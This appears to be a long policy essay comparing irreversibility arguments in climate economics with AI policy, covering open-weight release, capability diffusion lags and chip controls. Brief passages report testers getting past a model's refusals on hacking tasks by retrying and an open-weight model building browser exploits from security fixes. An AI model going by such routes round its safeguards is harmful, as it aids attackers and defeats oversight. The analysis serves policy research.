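# Irreversibility in climate policy and AI policy: where the analogy fails

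## The climate argument and its two irreversibilities

In environmental economics, a decision is irreversible when it removes an option that later decision-makers might have wanted. In climate policy, acting and waiting both have irreversible consequences, a situation called dual irreversibility. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so each ton emitted today commits later generations to some warming. Money spent on abatement (cutting greenhouse gas emissions) cannot be recovered if warming turns out to be mild. Economists have argued since the 1990s about which irreversibility should weigh more in deciding how fast to cut emissions.

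Debates about advanced AI also involve two kinds of irreversibility. A developer who builds or releases a dangerous system may be unable to take it back. Restraint, meaning any policy that delays or limits the development or use of advanced AI, postpones or loses growth, medical progress and other gains. Some of those losses are permanent; for example, a patient who dies before a cure arrives never benefits from it. Writers on AI policy have borrowed the climate argument, mostly to support acting early. How much of the argument applies to AI depends on which parts of it support the conclusion in the climate case, and the word "irreversible" does little to identify those parts.

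### Why irreversibility changes the best choice

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. Economists use a narrower idea, based on the choices that remain. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the standard two-period version. A planner decides whether to preserve an ecosystem or alter it, then learns what the ecosystem is worth. The planner can choose again only if the ecosystem was preserved, because altering it is permanent. Real cases are rarely this clear-cut, and an online essay, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, treats reversibility as a matter of degree that depends on how far the effects would fade on their own and how far people could reverse them.

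Ordinary cost-benefit analysis approves a project when its expected benefits exceed its expected costs. Two papers from 1974, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Arrow and Fisher and another by the French economist Claude Henry, showed that this rule can go wrong. When a project's consequences are uncertain and irreversible, and better information is on its way, it can be better to wait even if the expected benefits exceed the expected costs and waiting has costs of its own. Arrow and Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally restrict such activity to some extent.

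Suppose a dam in a valley would earn 2 now and 10 later, for a total of 12. If the valley stays wild, it will later prove to be worth either 16 or nothing, with equal probability, so 8 on average. If the choice is to build now or never, the dam is better by 12 to 8. But a planner who waits can still build later and earn 10. Without new information, waiting is worth 10, so building now is better. If the planner will learn the valley's true worth before the later choice, they can keep it wild if it is worth 16 and build the dam, earning 10, if it is worth nothing. Waiting is then worth 13 on average, which is more than the 12 from building now.

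Quasi-option value is the extra value of keeping later choices open while information is still arriving. Traeger defines it as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. In the valley example, that is 13 minus 10, or 3. He adds a "simple option value", the value of being able to build later even if no news comes, which here is 10 minus 8, or 2. The corrected rule is to build now only if the ordinary net benefit exceeds the sum of these two values. The dam's net benefit is 4 and the sum is 5, so the planner should wait.

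Investment theorists use a different measure under a similar name. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck count the whole net gain from being able to postpone, which in the valley is only 1 (13 minus 12). Both measures lead to the same decision if applied properly, but adding the wrong one to a cost-benefit calculation gives the wrong answer. Quasi-option value also depends on learning. The OECD explains in a chapter on the subject that uncertainty and irreversibility change the decision rule only when there is also a chance to gather new information.

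### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Preserving the valley costs only the dam's forgone earnings, and the planner can abandon preservation at any time. Pollution control requires spending that nobody can recover if it proves unnecessary. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, gives the examples of a coal-burning utility that has to install scrubbers, a firm that scraps working machines to buy more efficient ones, and a power company that pays extra for low-sulfur coal year after year. A government that imposes these sunk costs today gives up the chance to find out first whether they are needed. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out that loss, so it is biased toward adopting the policy.

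Ordinary analysis also errs in the other direction, by leaving out what Pindyck calls the "sunk benefit" of acting now. This benefit arises because greenhouse gas concentrations take many years to fall even after drastic cuts, and the damage to ecosystems can be permanent. In *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (1996), the economist Charles Kolstad observes that a society expecting to learn more may want to emit less today, to avoid environmental harm it cannot reverse, or to invest less in pollution control, to avoid buying equipment that turns out to be wasted.

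### Pindyck's two-period example

Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, illustrates the conflict with a numerical example. A planner decides now, and again in forty years, whether to spend 6% of GDP on abatement or nothing. Each time, spending the money cuts emissions from 10 units of carbon dioxide to 2. Today's emissions do no harm until the later date, and by then the planner knows which of two equally likely states is true. In the good state, carbon dioxide does no damage. In the bad state, the share of GDP lost is 1 − 1/(1 + 0.03M), where M is the number of units in the air, including whatever remains of the early emissions.

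Pindyck works the example twice, once with half of the early carbon dissipating over the forty years and once with none. The figures below come from his formula without his rounding. The last column is an average over the two states that includes the cost of later abatement but not of early abatement.

| Early carbon that remains | Early abatement | Bad-state loss without later abatement | Bad-state loss with later abatement | Expected later loss |
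|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | No | 31.0% | 17.4% | 11.68% |
| Half | Yes | 24.8% | 8.3% | 7.13% |
| All | No | 37.5% | 26.5% | 16.24% |
| All | Yes | 26.5% | 10.7% | 8.36% |

When half the carbon dissipates, early abatement reduces the expected loss by 4.5% of GDP but costs 6%, so waiting is better. When all of the carbon remains, the reduction is 7.9%, so acting at once is better. Pindyck's table gives 7.5% because he rounds the losses before subtracting, but the conclusion is the same. He then raises the cost of abatement to 8% of GDP and finds that the reduction is also 8%, so that the two irreversibilities balance. The unrounded reduction is still 7.9%, so waiting is slightly better.

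The gain does not move with the price of abatement, and the reason lies in the later decision. In the bad state, later abatement saves between 11% and 17% of GDP and costs 6% or 8%, so the planner chooses it in every row of the table. In the good state the planner never does. Neither choice depends on what happened forty years earlier. The expected bill for later abatement is therefore the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. If *k* is the share of early carbon that remains and *L* is the loss formula, the gain from acting early is

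½ × [*L*(10*k* + 2) − *L*(2*k* + 2)].

Given the odds and the damage formula, whether to act early depends on how much of the early carbon persists (*k*) and on the cost of acting. At a cost of 6%, acting early and waiting break even when about 70% of the early carbon remains. Elsewhere in the paper, Pindyck gives dissipation rates of 0.25% to 0.5% a year, which would leave 82% to 90% after forty years. At those rates, his example favors acting early if the cost is 6% and waiting if it is 8%.

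Learning has almost no effect on the decision to abate early. We can check this by making the planner choose later abatement without knowing the state. In the half-dissipation case, the planner abates in the later period anyway, and the gain from early abatement is still 4.5%. If no carbon dissipates, the gain is 7.4% without learning and 7.9% with it, above the 6% cost either way. Information is valuable because it lets the planner avoid spending 6% on unnecessary abatement in the good state. But it is worth about the same whether or not the planner abated early, so it gives hardly any reason to choose one over the other.

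In the valley example, waiting let the planner make the same decision about the same dam with better information. Pindyck's example is different because later abatement applies only to later emissions, and nobody can wait forty years and then abate what has already gone into the air. Early abatement can only be done now, so comparing its expected gain with its cost is enough to decide whether to do it. Pindyck correctly presents the 6% as money the planner will regret spending in the good state, but that regret is already included in the average over states.

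Learning matters more if a planner can postpone the policy itself. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, models a single permanent policy that ends all emissions of a pollutant for $2 billion, either today or in ten years. Under ordinary analysis, adopting it today comes out ahead by $0.5 billion. But waiting is better still, because it saves an expected $1.330 billion in policy costs, given an even chance that good news will make the policy unnecessary, and adds only $1.243 billion in expected pollution damage. The answer again depends on how long the pollutant persists, which is now weighed against the value of information. If the pollutant decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, the added damage rises to $1.492 billion and the planner should act at once.

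Counterintuitively, the argument for waiting in Pindyck's 2001 model becomes stronger when he widens the range of possible damages but keeps the average the same. A planner who waits still adopts the policy after ten years if the bad case occurs. Waiting avoids the regret of having paid for a policy that proves unnecessary, and that regret grows as the good case improves. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle". The model assumes that damage rises in proportion to pollution and that society is indifferent to risk, and he thinks neither is true of the climate.

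### Which irreversibility wins

Pindyck argues in the 2020 paper that the net effect of the two irreversibilities is ambiguous, because no country has experience of cutting emissions by half or more and because the effect of a given amount of warming on the economy is largely guesswork. He still leans toward early action because he thinks a small chance of catastrophe makes abatement worth buying as insurance, an argument that would hold even if every cost were recoverable.

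Fisher and Le (2014), in *Reflections on Climate Policy*, argue that the irreversibility of climate change matters far more than that of energy investment. (Anthony Fisher also co-wrote the 1974 paper.) Energy investments last for years or decades, they argue, while changes to the climate last for centuries or millennia, so a model that treats the two alike will be misleading. In their view, a policy that is too mild can impose extraordinary costs for centuries, while governments can reverse one that is too strict within a few decades, and cheaply, provided that they do so as equipment comes up for replacement.

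Fisher and Le's timescale argument shows that the commitment to abatement is short, but not that the cost is small. When a solar farm wears out after thirty years, the next planner is free to build something else, but the money spent on it cannot be recovered. In Pindyck's example, the result depends on the size of the cost, however long the equipment lasts. Fisher and Le address size separately, with estimates that holding carbon dioxide to 450 parts per million would cost 1% to 2% of world GDP. An expense of that order would pass Pindyck's test even if half the carbon dissipated, though his 6% pays for a different cut and the figures are not strictly comparable.

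Fisher and Le's second argument weakens the case for waiting more than their first. Models of the problem tend to treat clean energy as one irreversible investment that society either makes or puts off. In practice, a country that puts it off still needs electricity and builds another coal plant, whose cost is also sunk. Because both paths involve sunk capital, the irreversibility of investment gives no general reason to prefer dirty energy.

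A separate dispute is over whether society should cut emissions more today when harm is irreversible and knowledge is improving. Kolstad found that this holds only in part, although Arrow, Fisher and Henry can be read as having shown it in general. Pindyck summarizes an early Kolstad model in which the pollutant is permanent. In that model, faster learning lowers initial emissions if abatement involves no sunk cost, but could raise or lower them if some of the cost is sunk.

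In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein worked out conditions under which the prospect of learning calls for more caution now, and others under which it calls for less. In *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997), Alistair and David Ulph showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither set, so Epstein's conditions do not settle which applies to climate, and they derived a condition of their own. In the working-paper version, they also ran an empirical model and found that, for most parameter values, a society that expects better information should cut emissions less today than one that does not. Times Higher Education reported the work as a finding that cutting carbon dioxide would be economically damaging, but the result only compares the best policy with learning to the best policy without it, and both may involve substantial cuts.

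Learning can favor delay because a later generation with good information can correct a mistake by cutting emissions harder. The persistence of carbon prevents that correction only if it would require negative emissions, meaning removing carbon from the air, and that generation has no means of doing so. Pommeret and Prieur (2009), in *Double Irreversibility and Environmental Policy Design*, report that this limit never applied in Kolstad's simulations, which is why the simulations favored higher emissions. It doesn't apply in Pindyck's example either, where the planner never goes below 2 units. Persistence still raises the damage in that example, but it doesn't remove any of the planner's options.

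The effect of learning also depends on attitudes to risk. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found that for small risks, scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if "prudence", the strength of the motive to save against an uncertain future, is more than twice risk aversion. With the utility functions that economists use most, this requires a coefficient of relative risk aversion below one. Pindyck puts society's coefficient between 2 and 5. In that range, the prospect of learning is a reason for *less* prevention today, unless the limit on later correction takes effect.

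Some economists dispute this narrow reading of the 1974 result. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the conditions in this literature are sufficient but not necessary, so keeping options open can still be optimal in a model that fails them. They regard the genuine exceptions as special cases that probably matter little in practice. Pommeret and Prieur also depart from the results favoring delay. In their calibrated model, a planner who ignores both irreversibilities pollutes too much, although the result reverses if abatement is cheap enough. Saphores and Carr find that society should curb emissions immediately when uncertainty is large enough, but that there is no simple rule when it is small.

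The results of these models differ because their definitions of irreversibility and their cost assumptions differ, and no general theorem settles the question. Anyone arguing from irreversibility to early action has to show that the harm persists, that later correction will be impossible or too weak, and that acting early costs less than the harm it prevents. For carbon, the first is well established, but the other two depend on numbers that economists still dispute.

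### From climate to AI

Some climate and energy researchers extend the climate argument to AI. An essay in Resources (2026), the magazine of the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, describes AI as "like climate change on steroids". It argues that both risks are global, possibly catastrophic and possibly irreversible, since a superintelligent system, once released, is unlikely to be contained again. The essay draws on the late climate economist Martin Weitzman, who argued that even an improbable catastrophe can justify strong policy. It also notes that the worst climate risks lie decades or centuries away, while some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within several years. It therefore concludes that work on reducing the AI risks must start immediately.

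Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, make a related argument. According to *Option value: an introductory guide*, they have used option value to argue for reducing existential risk. Humanity can recover from most mistakes but not from extinction, so avoiding extinction keeps every other choice open. The guide adds that option value may also help with questions such as climate change and differential progress, the idea of advancing some technologies ahead of others.

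The *Resources* essay uses only half of the climate argument. It grants that the benefits of AI could be massive, but it does not treat losing or delaying them as a second irreversibility to weigh against the first. The shorter horizon also weakens the essay's case somewhat. Fisher and Le could dismiss the investment side because carbon outlasts power plants by centuries, but a danger being a few years away does not by itself show that its effects would last longer than those of restraint.

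A full transfer would replace emissions with dangerous AI development, abatement with restraint, and the 6% of GDP with forgone benefits. For Pindyck's example to apply, development must leave behind something that lasts, as carbon does, and that restraint today would have prevented. There must also be a damage function, a formula that converts a physical change into a loss of output or welfare, so that harm and cost are in the same units. The planner in the example learns which state is true just by waiting forty years, whether emissions are 2 units or 10. For AI, that would mean people would learn about the harm however little anyone used the technology.

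Pindyck doesn't need to defend some of his other premises because they are so natural for the climate. The chance of the bad state is one half whatever the planner does, because carbon dioxide does not react to policy. One planner decides for the whole world, so no country can leave emissions cuts to others or gain by emitting first. Caution costs a known sum, achieves a known reduction in emissions, and has no other consequences. In the example, the economy that abated early has the same technology forty years later as the economy that waited.

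## Persistence and spread: carbon dioxide compared with AI capability

In Pindyck's example, early abatement is worth its cost only if most of today's emissions still do harm forty years later. Earth system scientists have estimated how much of the carbon and the warming remains after forty years and after much longer periods. The possible results of advanced AI range from downloadable models to human extinction, and nobody appears to have measured how quickly any of them fades. AI capability also spreads to other developers within months, so a developer who holds back may only delay what another will do.

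### How carbon dioxide leaves the air

Carbon dioxide does not break down in the air. It moves into plants, seawater and eventually rock, at very different speeds. *Assessing the lifetime of anthropogenic CO2* (Kaufhold, Willeit and colleagues, 2025) simulates this process over 100,000 years for a range of total emissions up to 5,000 billion metric tons of carbon, slightly more than the estimated maximum in conventional fossil fuel reserves.

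Land and sea start absorbing carbon dioxide at once, because plants grow faster when the air holds more of it and surface water dissolves some. By the time the concentration peaked in the simulations, land and sea had taken up 34% to 61% of emissions, with lower shares at higher emissions. The surface water then approaches balance with the air, and further uptake depends on currents carrying carbon into the deep ocean, which takes centuries. Over thousands of years, carbonate minerals dissolve on the seabed and on land, which restores the ocean's ability to absorb more. Only the weathering of silicate rocks removes the remainder, on a timescale of roughly 100,000 years.

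In these simulations, removing 75% of the carbon from the air takes between 197 and 1,820 years after the peak. Larger emissions take longer, partly because the sea absorbs carbon less readily as it fills and partly because warming slows the currents. About 10% is still in the air after 10,000 years and about 4.3% after 100,000 years, when the planet is still 0.1°C to 1.4°C warmer than in preindustrial times.

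No one can check such figures by observation, and model results differ most in the middle of the curve. Earlier studies put the share left after 10,000 years at 5% to 35%, depending on the model and the size of the emissions. Kaufhold and colleagues' estimate is near the low end because rock weathers faster in their model. The differences hardly matter for a decision about the next forty years, because in all the models a substantial share of the carbon outlasts any power plant and any government's planning horizon.

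### Warming after emissions stop

Damage depends more on warming than on carbon dioxide itself, and in the first decades after emissions stop, warming declines much less than the concentration of the gas. In *flat10MIP*, Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues (2025) ran ten climate models with emissions of 10 billion tons of carbon a year for a century, close to the present rate, and then set emissions to zero. The carbon dioxide concentration then fell, but the temperature stayed roughly level.

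Surface temperature stays roughly level after emissions stop because two effects almost cancel. The deep ocean is still cold, and as it warms it draws less heat from the surface, so the surface keeps warming. Plants and seawater also continue to take up carbon dioxide, which cools the surface. In *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment*, a preprint from May 2026, Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues estimate that after fifty years the first effect adds about 0.22°C and the second removes about 0.23°C. They regard the match as a coincidence between two unrelated rates. The effects cancel only approximately in any single model, and eight of the ten models they studied cool slightly while the other two warm.

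*A normalised framework for the Zero Emissions Commitment* (Williams, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models in which emissions stop after 1,000 billion tons of carbon. Over the next 50 years, the temperature change ranged from 0.3°C of cooling to 0.28°C of warming, with an average of 0.11°C of cooling. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, estimates that this much carbon warms the planet by about 1.65°C. By that estimate, about 93% of the warming remained after 50 years, on average.

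Pindyck's example ties damage to the carbon still in the air. Real carbon leaves faster at first than his dissipation rates imply. With parameters from the middle of the ranges that Sanderson and colleagues give for their carbon model, about half of a pulse remains in the air after forty years. A planner who looked at the concentration alone would then wait, even at an abatement cost of 6% of GDP. But if 93% of the *warming* remains, early abatement gains about 7.5% of GDP, so it is worth doing at a cost of 6% but not at 8%. Pindyck's own rates give the same answer.

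### Reversing the warming

If people could take carbon back out of the air, the stock would be reversible. The flat10MIP project also tested this. In its simulation, emissions stay constant for a century and fall to zero over the next fifty years. Carbon removal then begins, rises to 10 billion tons a year, and stays there for a century. By the end, removals equal total emissions, 1,250 billion tons of carbon.

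Global average temperature mostly falls back as carbon dioxide does. Depending on the model, it ends between about 0.7°C below and 0.5°C above the pre-industrial level. In most models, the temperature at a given level of net emissions is within about 10% of what it would be if the two were proportional. The simplified climate models that the IPCC also uses tend to show more cooling than the detailed ones, so estimates based on the simplified models may be optimistic.

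Warming is therefore largely reversible in principle, but the experiment needs 150 years of net removal, most of it at about the rate at which the world now emits. No existing industry works at anything like that scale. Global averages also leave out some of the losses. Extinct species do not return when the planet cools, and in the simulations the ocean still holds 100 to 200 billion tons of extra carbon at the end. For a planner today, carbon emissions are irreversible in the sense that reversing them would be very slow and probably very expensive.

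### What AI leaves behind

The closest counterpart to carbon in the air is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, copy and run. A hosted model stays on computers that the developer controls. The UK government's AI Security Institute compares the hacking ability of the two kinds of model in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which explains that the developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, block users, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that releases the weights permanently gives up these options.

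Model weights do not decay, and undoing their release would require every holder to delete every copy, which nobody could verify. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests before release, but anyone with the weights can often remove that training easily. In AISI's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

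A released model may still become less dangerous as software companies fix the flaws it can exploit and defenders get better tools. No one seems to have estimated how fast this happens, and the speed must differ between kinds of harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Each attack stops working once the user's browser updates, but the same weights can then be used to build an attack from the next fix. Biological threats would probably fade more slowly, since vaccinating a population takes much longer than updating a browser.

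Every additional ton of carbon dioxide adds some warming, whereas a second open-weight model with the same capabilities as the first adds little to what people can already do. The best released model sets the level of publicly available capability, which new releases can raise but no one can lower.

Published methods last in much the same way. A training technique that has appeared in a paper disappears only if everyone forgets it, and techniques usually fall out of use because someone has found a better one. But a method is harder to use than a finished model, because turning a method into a model takes chips, data and skilled engineers. A government can still restrict chips after a method is public, so publishing a method gives up less control than releasing weights does.

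Economic dependence on AI is more like dependence on a power grid than like carbon dioxide in the air. If a hospital stops training people to do what its software does, or a bank closes the department that checked loans by hand, it can reverse the decision by hiring, retraining and rebuilding the old procedures. The cost of doing so probably rises the longer it has relied on the system. Some economic models assume that adoption is irreversible, but estimates of how long recovery would take are missing here too. Dependence also makes hosted models less reversible, because the developer can still switch a model off, but the decision becomes much harder once hospitals and banks need it. Open weights are safer for the user in this respect, since no provider can change or withdraw the model.

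Human extinction cannot be undone, and neither, by definition, can a permanent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems that act against their interests. Neither outcome has a decay rate to measure. They are the clearest cases of irreversibility in the AI debate, but they differ from carbon dioxide emissions because the act that risks them may leave nothing behind. If a developer runs a dangerous hosted system for a year without a disaster and then deletes it, the risk from that year is over. Carbon dioxide emitted in a year without a disaster still warms the planet in the next. The permanence of extinction makes the possible loss enormous, but it does not show that each year of AI development adds to a lasting stock of danger. Showing that would require identifying something that remains, such as released weights or published methods.

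Some parts of AI development are easy to reverse. When a developer withdraws a hosted model, little remains except its past outputs, whatever people did with them and any stolen copies. Chips wear out, and newer ones soon outnumber them. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the computing capacity the industry adds each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, the chips installed in one quarter provide about a sixteenth of the capacity of those installed in a quarter three years later. Selling chips to the wrong buyer therefore matters less every year, although any weights trained on them remain.

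### How fast capability grows and spreads

Energy systems change slowly because the equipment lasts for decades. Warming is also gradual. By the IPCC estimate above, another year of emissions at the 2023 rate adds about 0.02°C, so a government that settles its climate policy a year late faces almost the same climate as it did a year earlier.

AI policy has much less time than climate policy. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that the time horizons of closed models double about every 5.5 months. At that rate, they become about 4.5 times as long in a year. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving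 rapidly* that models' skills relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's model horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times are systematically wrong.

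A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's reports on their internal AI use. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections imply. If this is right, AI may take longer to transform real research than the METR trend suggests. The objection matters less for estimates of how quickly capability spreads, which depend on how soon one developer's model matches another's on the same test.

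The best evidence on spread is the lag between the strongest closed models and the strongest open-weight ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures this lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model on a general index. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3.

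Others have measured the lag with different tests. Epoch AI uses its own general capability index, and Mozilla uses METR's time horizons. AISI studied the lag in cybersecurity, and Barry later did the same for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Source | Test | Date | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index | December 2026 | 93 days (177 for the best US model) |
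| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | METR time horizons | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag is probably somewhat longer than the general indexes suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for. Raschka points out that the leading companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. But AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity for models released through most of 2025, so open-weight models have been catching up on its tests.

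When progress is fast, even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months and calculates that closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If the length of task that closed models can handle doubled every three months instead of every 5.5, the same lag would raise that ratio to about 2.8. This helps explain why CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models, although AISI placed it only months behind.

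Capability also becomes cheaper as it spreads. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, which may not reflect the cost of running the models, and V4-Pro did much worse in a long simulated attack on a company network. But on the shorter tasks, a capability that one company had controlled became available to anyone, at a much lower price, in less than half a year.

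### Restricting only the leading developers

Suppose a government stops its leading developers from releasing anything more capable than what they have already released, but does not restrict other developers. If the others keep up their present pace, they will reach the same level in a few months, and the restriction will no longer limit what is publicly available.

Suppose public access to some capability does harm *h* every month from the day a model with that capability is first published. If a developer withholds its weights but a rival publishes an equally capable model *L* months later, withholding has delayed the harm by *L* months and avoided *h* × *L* of it, however long the weights last. With the lags in the table, that is three to seven months of harm.

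Abating carbon emissions has a much longer-lasting effect than withholding an AI model. If one country leaves a ton of coal in the ground, the carbon stays out of the air for as long as the coal stays there. Other countries' emissions do not cancel this benefit, although cheaper coal may lead them to burn somewhat more, which offsets part of it. Carbon's persistence therefore makes both emissions and abatement long-lasting. With AI, releasing a model is permanent, but one developer's decision not to release it delays the availability of an equivalent model by only a few months. The permanence of released weights is a strong argument for a restriction that covers everyone who could soon build an equivalent model, but a much weaker argument for one developer or country to hold back alone.

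A few months can still be valuable. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without the safeguards. Fixes made in that time reduce *h* itself, so a short delay can have a lasting benefit. If nobody uses the delay to prepare, it only postpones the harm.

The lag measured today may also be a poor guide to the lag under a restriction. Developers behind the leaders can copy published methods and train on the outputs of the leading models, a practice called distillation. If the leaders stopped, the others could probably still catch up with the last public models, but they might then progress more slowly because they would have no one to copy. No government has tried such a restriction, so the size of the effect is unknown.

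A rule that applied to only one of the leading companies would achieve even less. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Any one of the three companies could stop without much effect on the best publicly available model.

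### Chips as a brake on spread

People can copy model weights and methods for almost nothing, but training a leading model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which they can't copy. A few countries control the supply of these chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

The best Chinese open-weight model is only three months behind despite this sevenfold difference, but chips may still be important. The figures count chips by the country where they are installed, and a company can also rent chips in data centers abroad. If a government prevented that, the lag might be longer.

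Suppose, for example, that a chip shortage doubled the time between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year. Suppose also that each new model was still 64 days behind on release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, and that closed models kept improving. The lag just before each new release would rise from about eight months to about fourteen, and the average lag would rise from about five months to about eight.

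The calculation does not show that chip controls would slow releases this much. It may also underestimate their effect, since a developer with fewer chips might release weaker models as well as fewer. If controls do slow the followers, a restriction on leading developers would gain more time with the controls in place than without them.

But chip controls have limits. They do nothing about weights that are already public, which take far less computing power to run than to train. They also need constant enforcement, because a developer who regains access to chips can start training again. American companies also publish weights. Raschka puts Amazon's open-weight model Ergo 177 days behind the best closed models. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals fell back, Ergo would become the best open-weight model, and the lag would grow from about three months to about six. Controls on China cannot make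 the lag much longer than six months while American companies keep releasing models that close to the frontier. Restricting American releases would take a separate decision, and according to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

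## Damages: climate estimates and the missing scale for AI harm

If a developer delays the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months, the benefit depends on how much harm the capability does each month, which the previous section called *h* and left without a value. Climate economists have been estimating the equivalent for carbon dioxide since about 1990. Their measure, the social cost of carbon, is the present value of the damage from one more ton of emissions. Recent estimates run from about $30 to well over $1,000 a ton. Researchers who study AI risk have no agreed unit that they could price this way, and most of their estimates are probabilities of disaster.

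### From a ton of carbon dioxide to a price

A social cost of carbon comes from a series of calculations, of which the early ones are the most reliable. According to Pindyck, a billion tons of carbon dioxide adds 0.128 parts per million to the concentration in the air, before land and sea absorb some of it. Instruments measure the concentration directly, so scientists can check this step every year.

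The next link, from concentration to temperature, depends mainly on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the concentration doubles. In 2020, Pindyck collected best estimates from 131 studies and found 115 of them between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. He also pointed out that decades of research had not narrowed the range. A year later, the IPCC narrowed its likely range to between 2.5°C and 4°C.

After temperature comes the damage function. The best-known one belongs to DICE, a model of the climate and the world economy that William Nordhaus has developed since about 1990. In the version that Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe, the share of world output lost at a warming of *T* degrees is

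0.003467 × *T*².

At 3°C, this is 0.003467 × 9, or 3.1% of output. At 4.5°C it is 7.0%.

The 3.1% is the sum of three parts: 1.6 points from a synthesis of published studies, 1 point from a study of climate tipping points, and 0.5 points as Barrage and Nordhaus's own allowance for what the studies leave out, including extreme events, social unrest and the loss of species. The formula also leaves out how fast the planet warms. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026) explains that speed matters because rapid change forces people to replace infrastructure before it wears out. In their working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus put a "warning label" on the formula for large temperature increases because they fitted it only to warming of 1°C to 4°C.

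This curve can be used to estimate a rough price for a ton of carbon dioxide. By the IPCC estimate in the previous section, one ton warms the planet by about 0.45 trillionths of a degree. At 3°C of warming, damages on the DICE curve rise by 2.1% of output per degree. If the world produces $130 trillion a year, one more ton therefore costs about $1.20 a year for as long as the warming lasts. If that is forever, the total loss is equivalent to $24 today at a discount rate of 5%, or $120 at 1%.

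In DICE the annual loss grows with the economy, so the discount rate matters even more. Barrage and Nordhaus put the social cost of carbon for 2020 at $66 in their baseline, but at $32 with a constant discount rate of 5% and $485 with a rate of 1%. Researchers cannot determine the right rate by observation, because it depends partly on how much weight people today should give to later generations.

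Differences in discounting also explain some apparent disagreements. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) estimates $185 a ton, almost three times the DICE baseline. But it uses a discount rate of 2%, and at that rate DICE gives $176.

### How much does a degree of warming cost?

Estimates of the damage itself differ more widely. Most statistical studies compare countries' output in unusually warm and unusually cool years and imply that a permanent rise of 1°C lowers output by 1% to 3%. Bilal and Känzig (2024), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, estimate a loss of more than 20% from the same rise.

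The difference comes from whether a study uses local or global temperature. The usual method removes anything that affects all countries in the same year, so that a world recession is not mistaken for an effect of the weather. Bilal and Känzig argue that this also removes most of the damage, because droughts, storms and extreme rainfall depend on global temperature, especially that of the oceans. They therefore relate world output to natural swings in global temperature. In their data on 173 countries since 1960, a 1°C rise lowers world output per person by 14% six years later, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 22%. These rises partly fade, so they scale the result up to estimate the effect of a permanent one.

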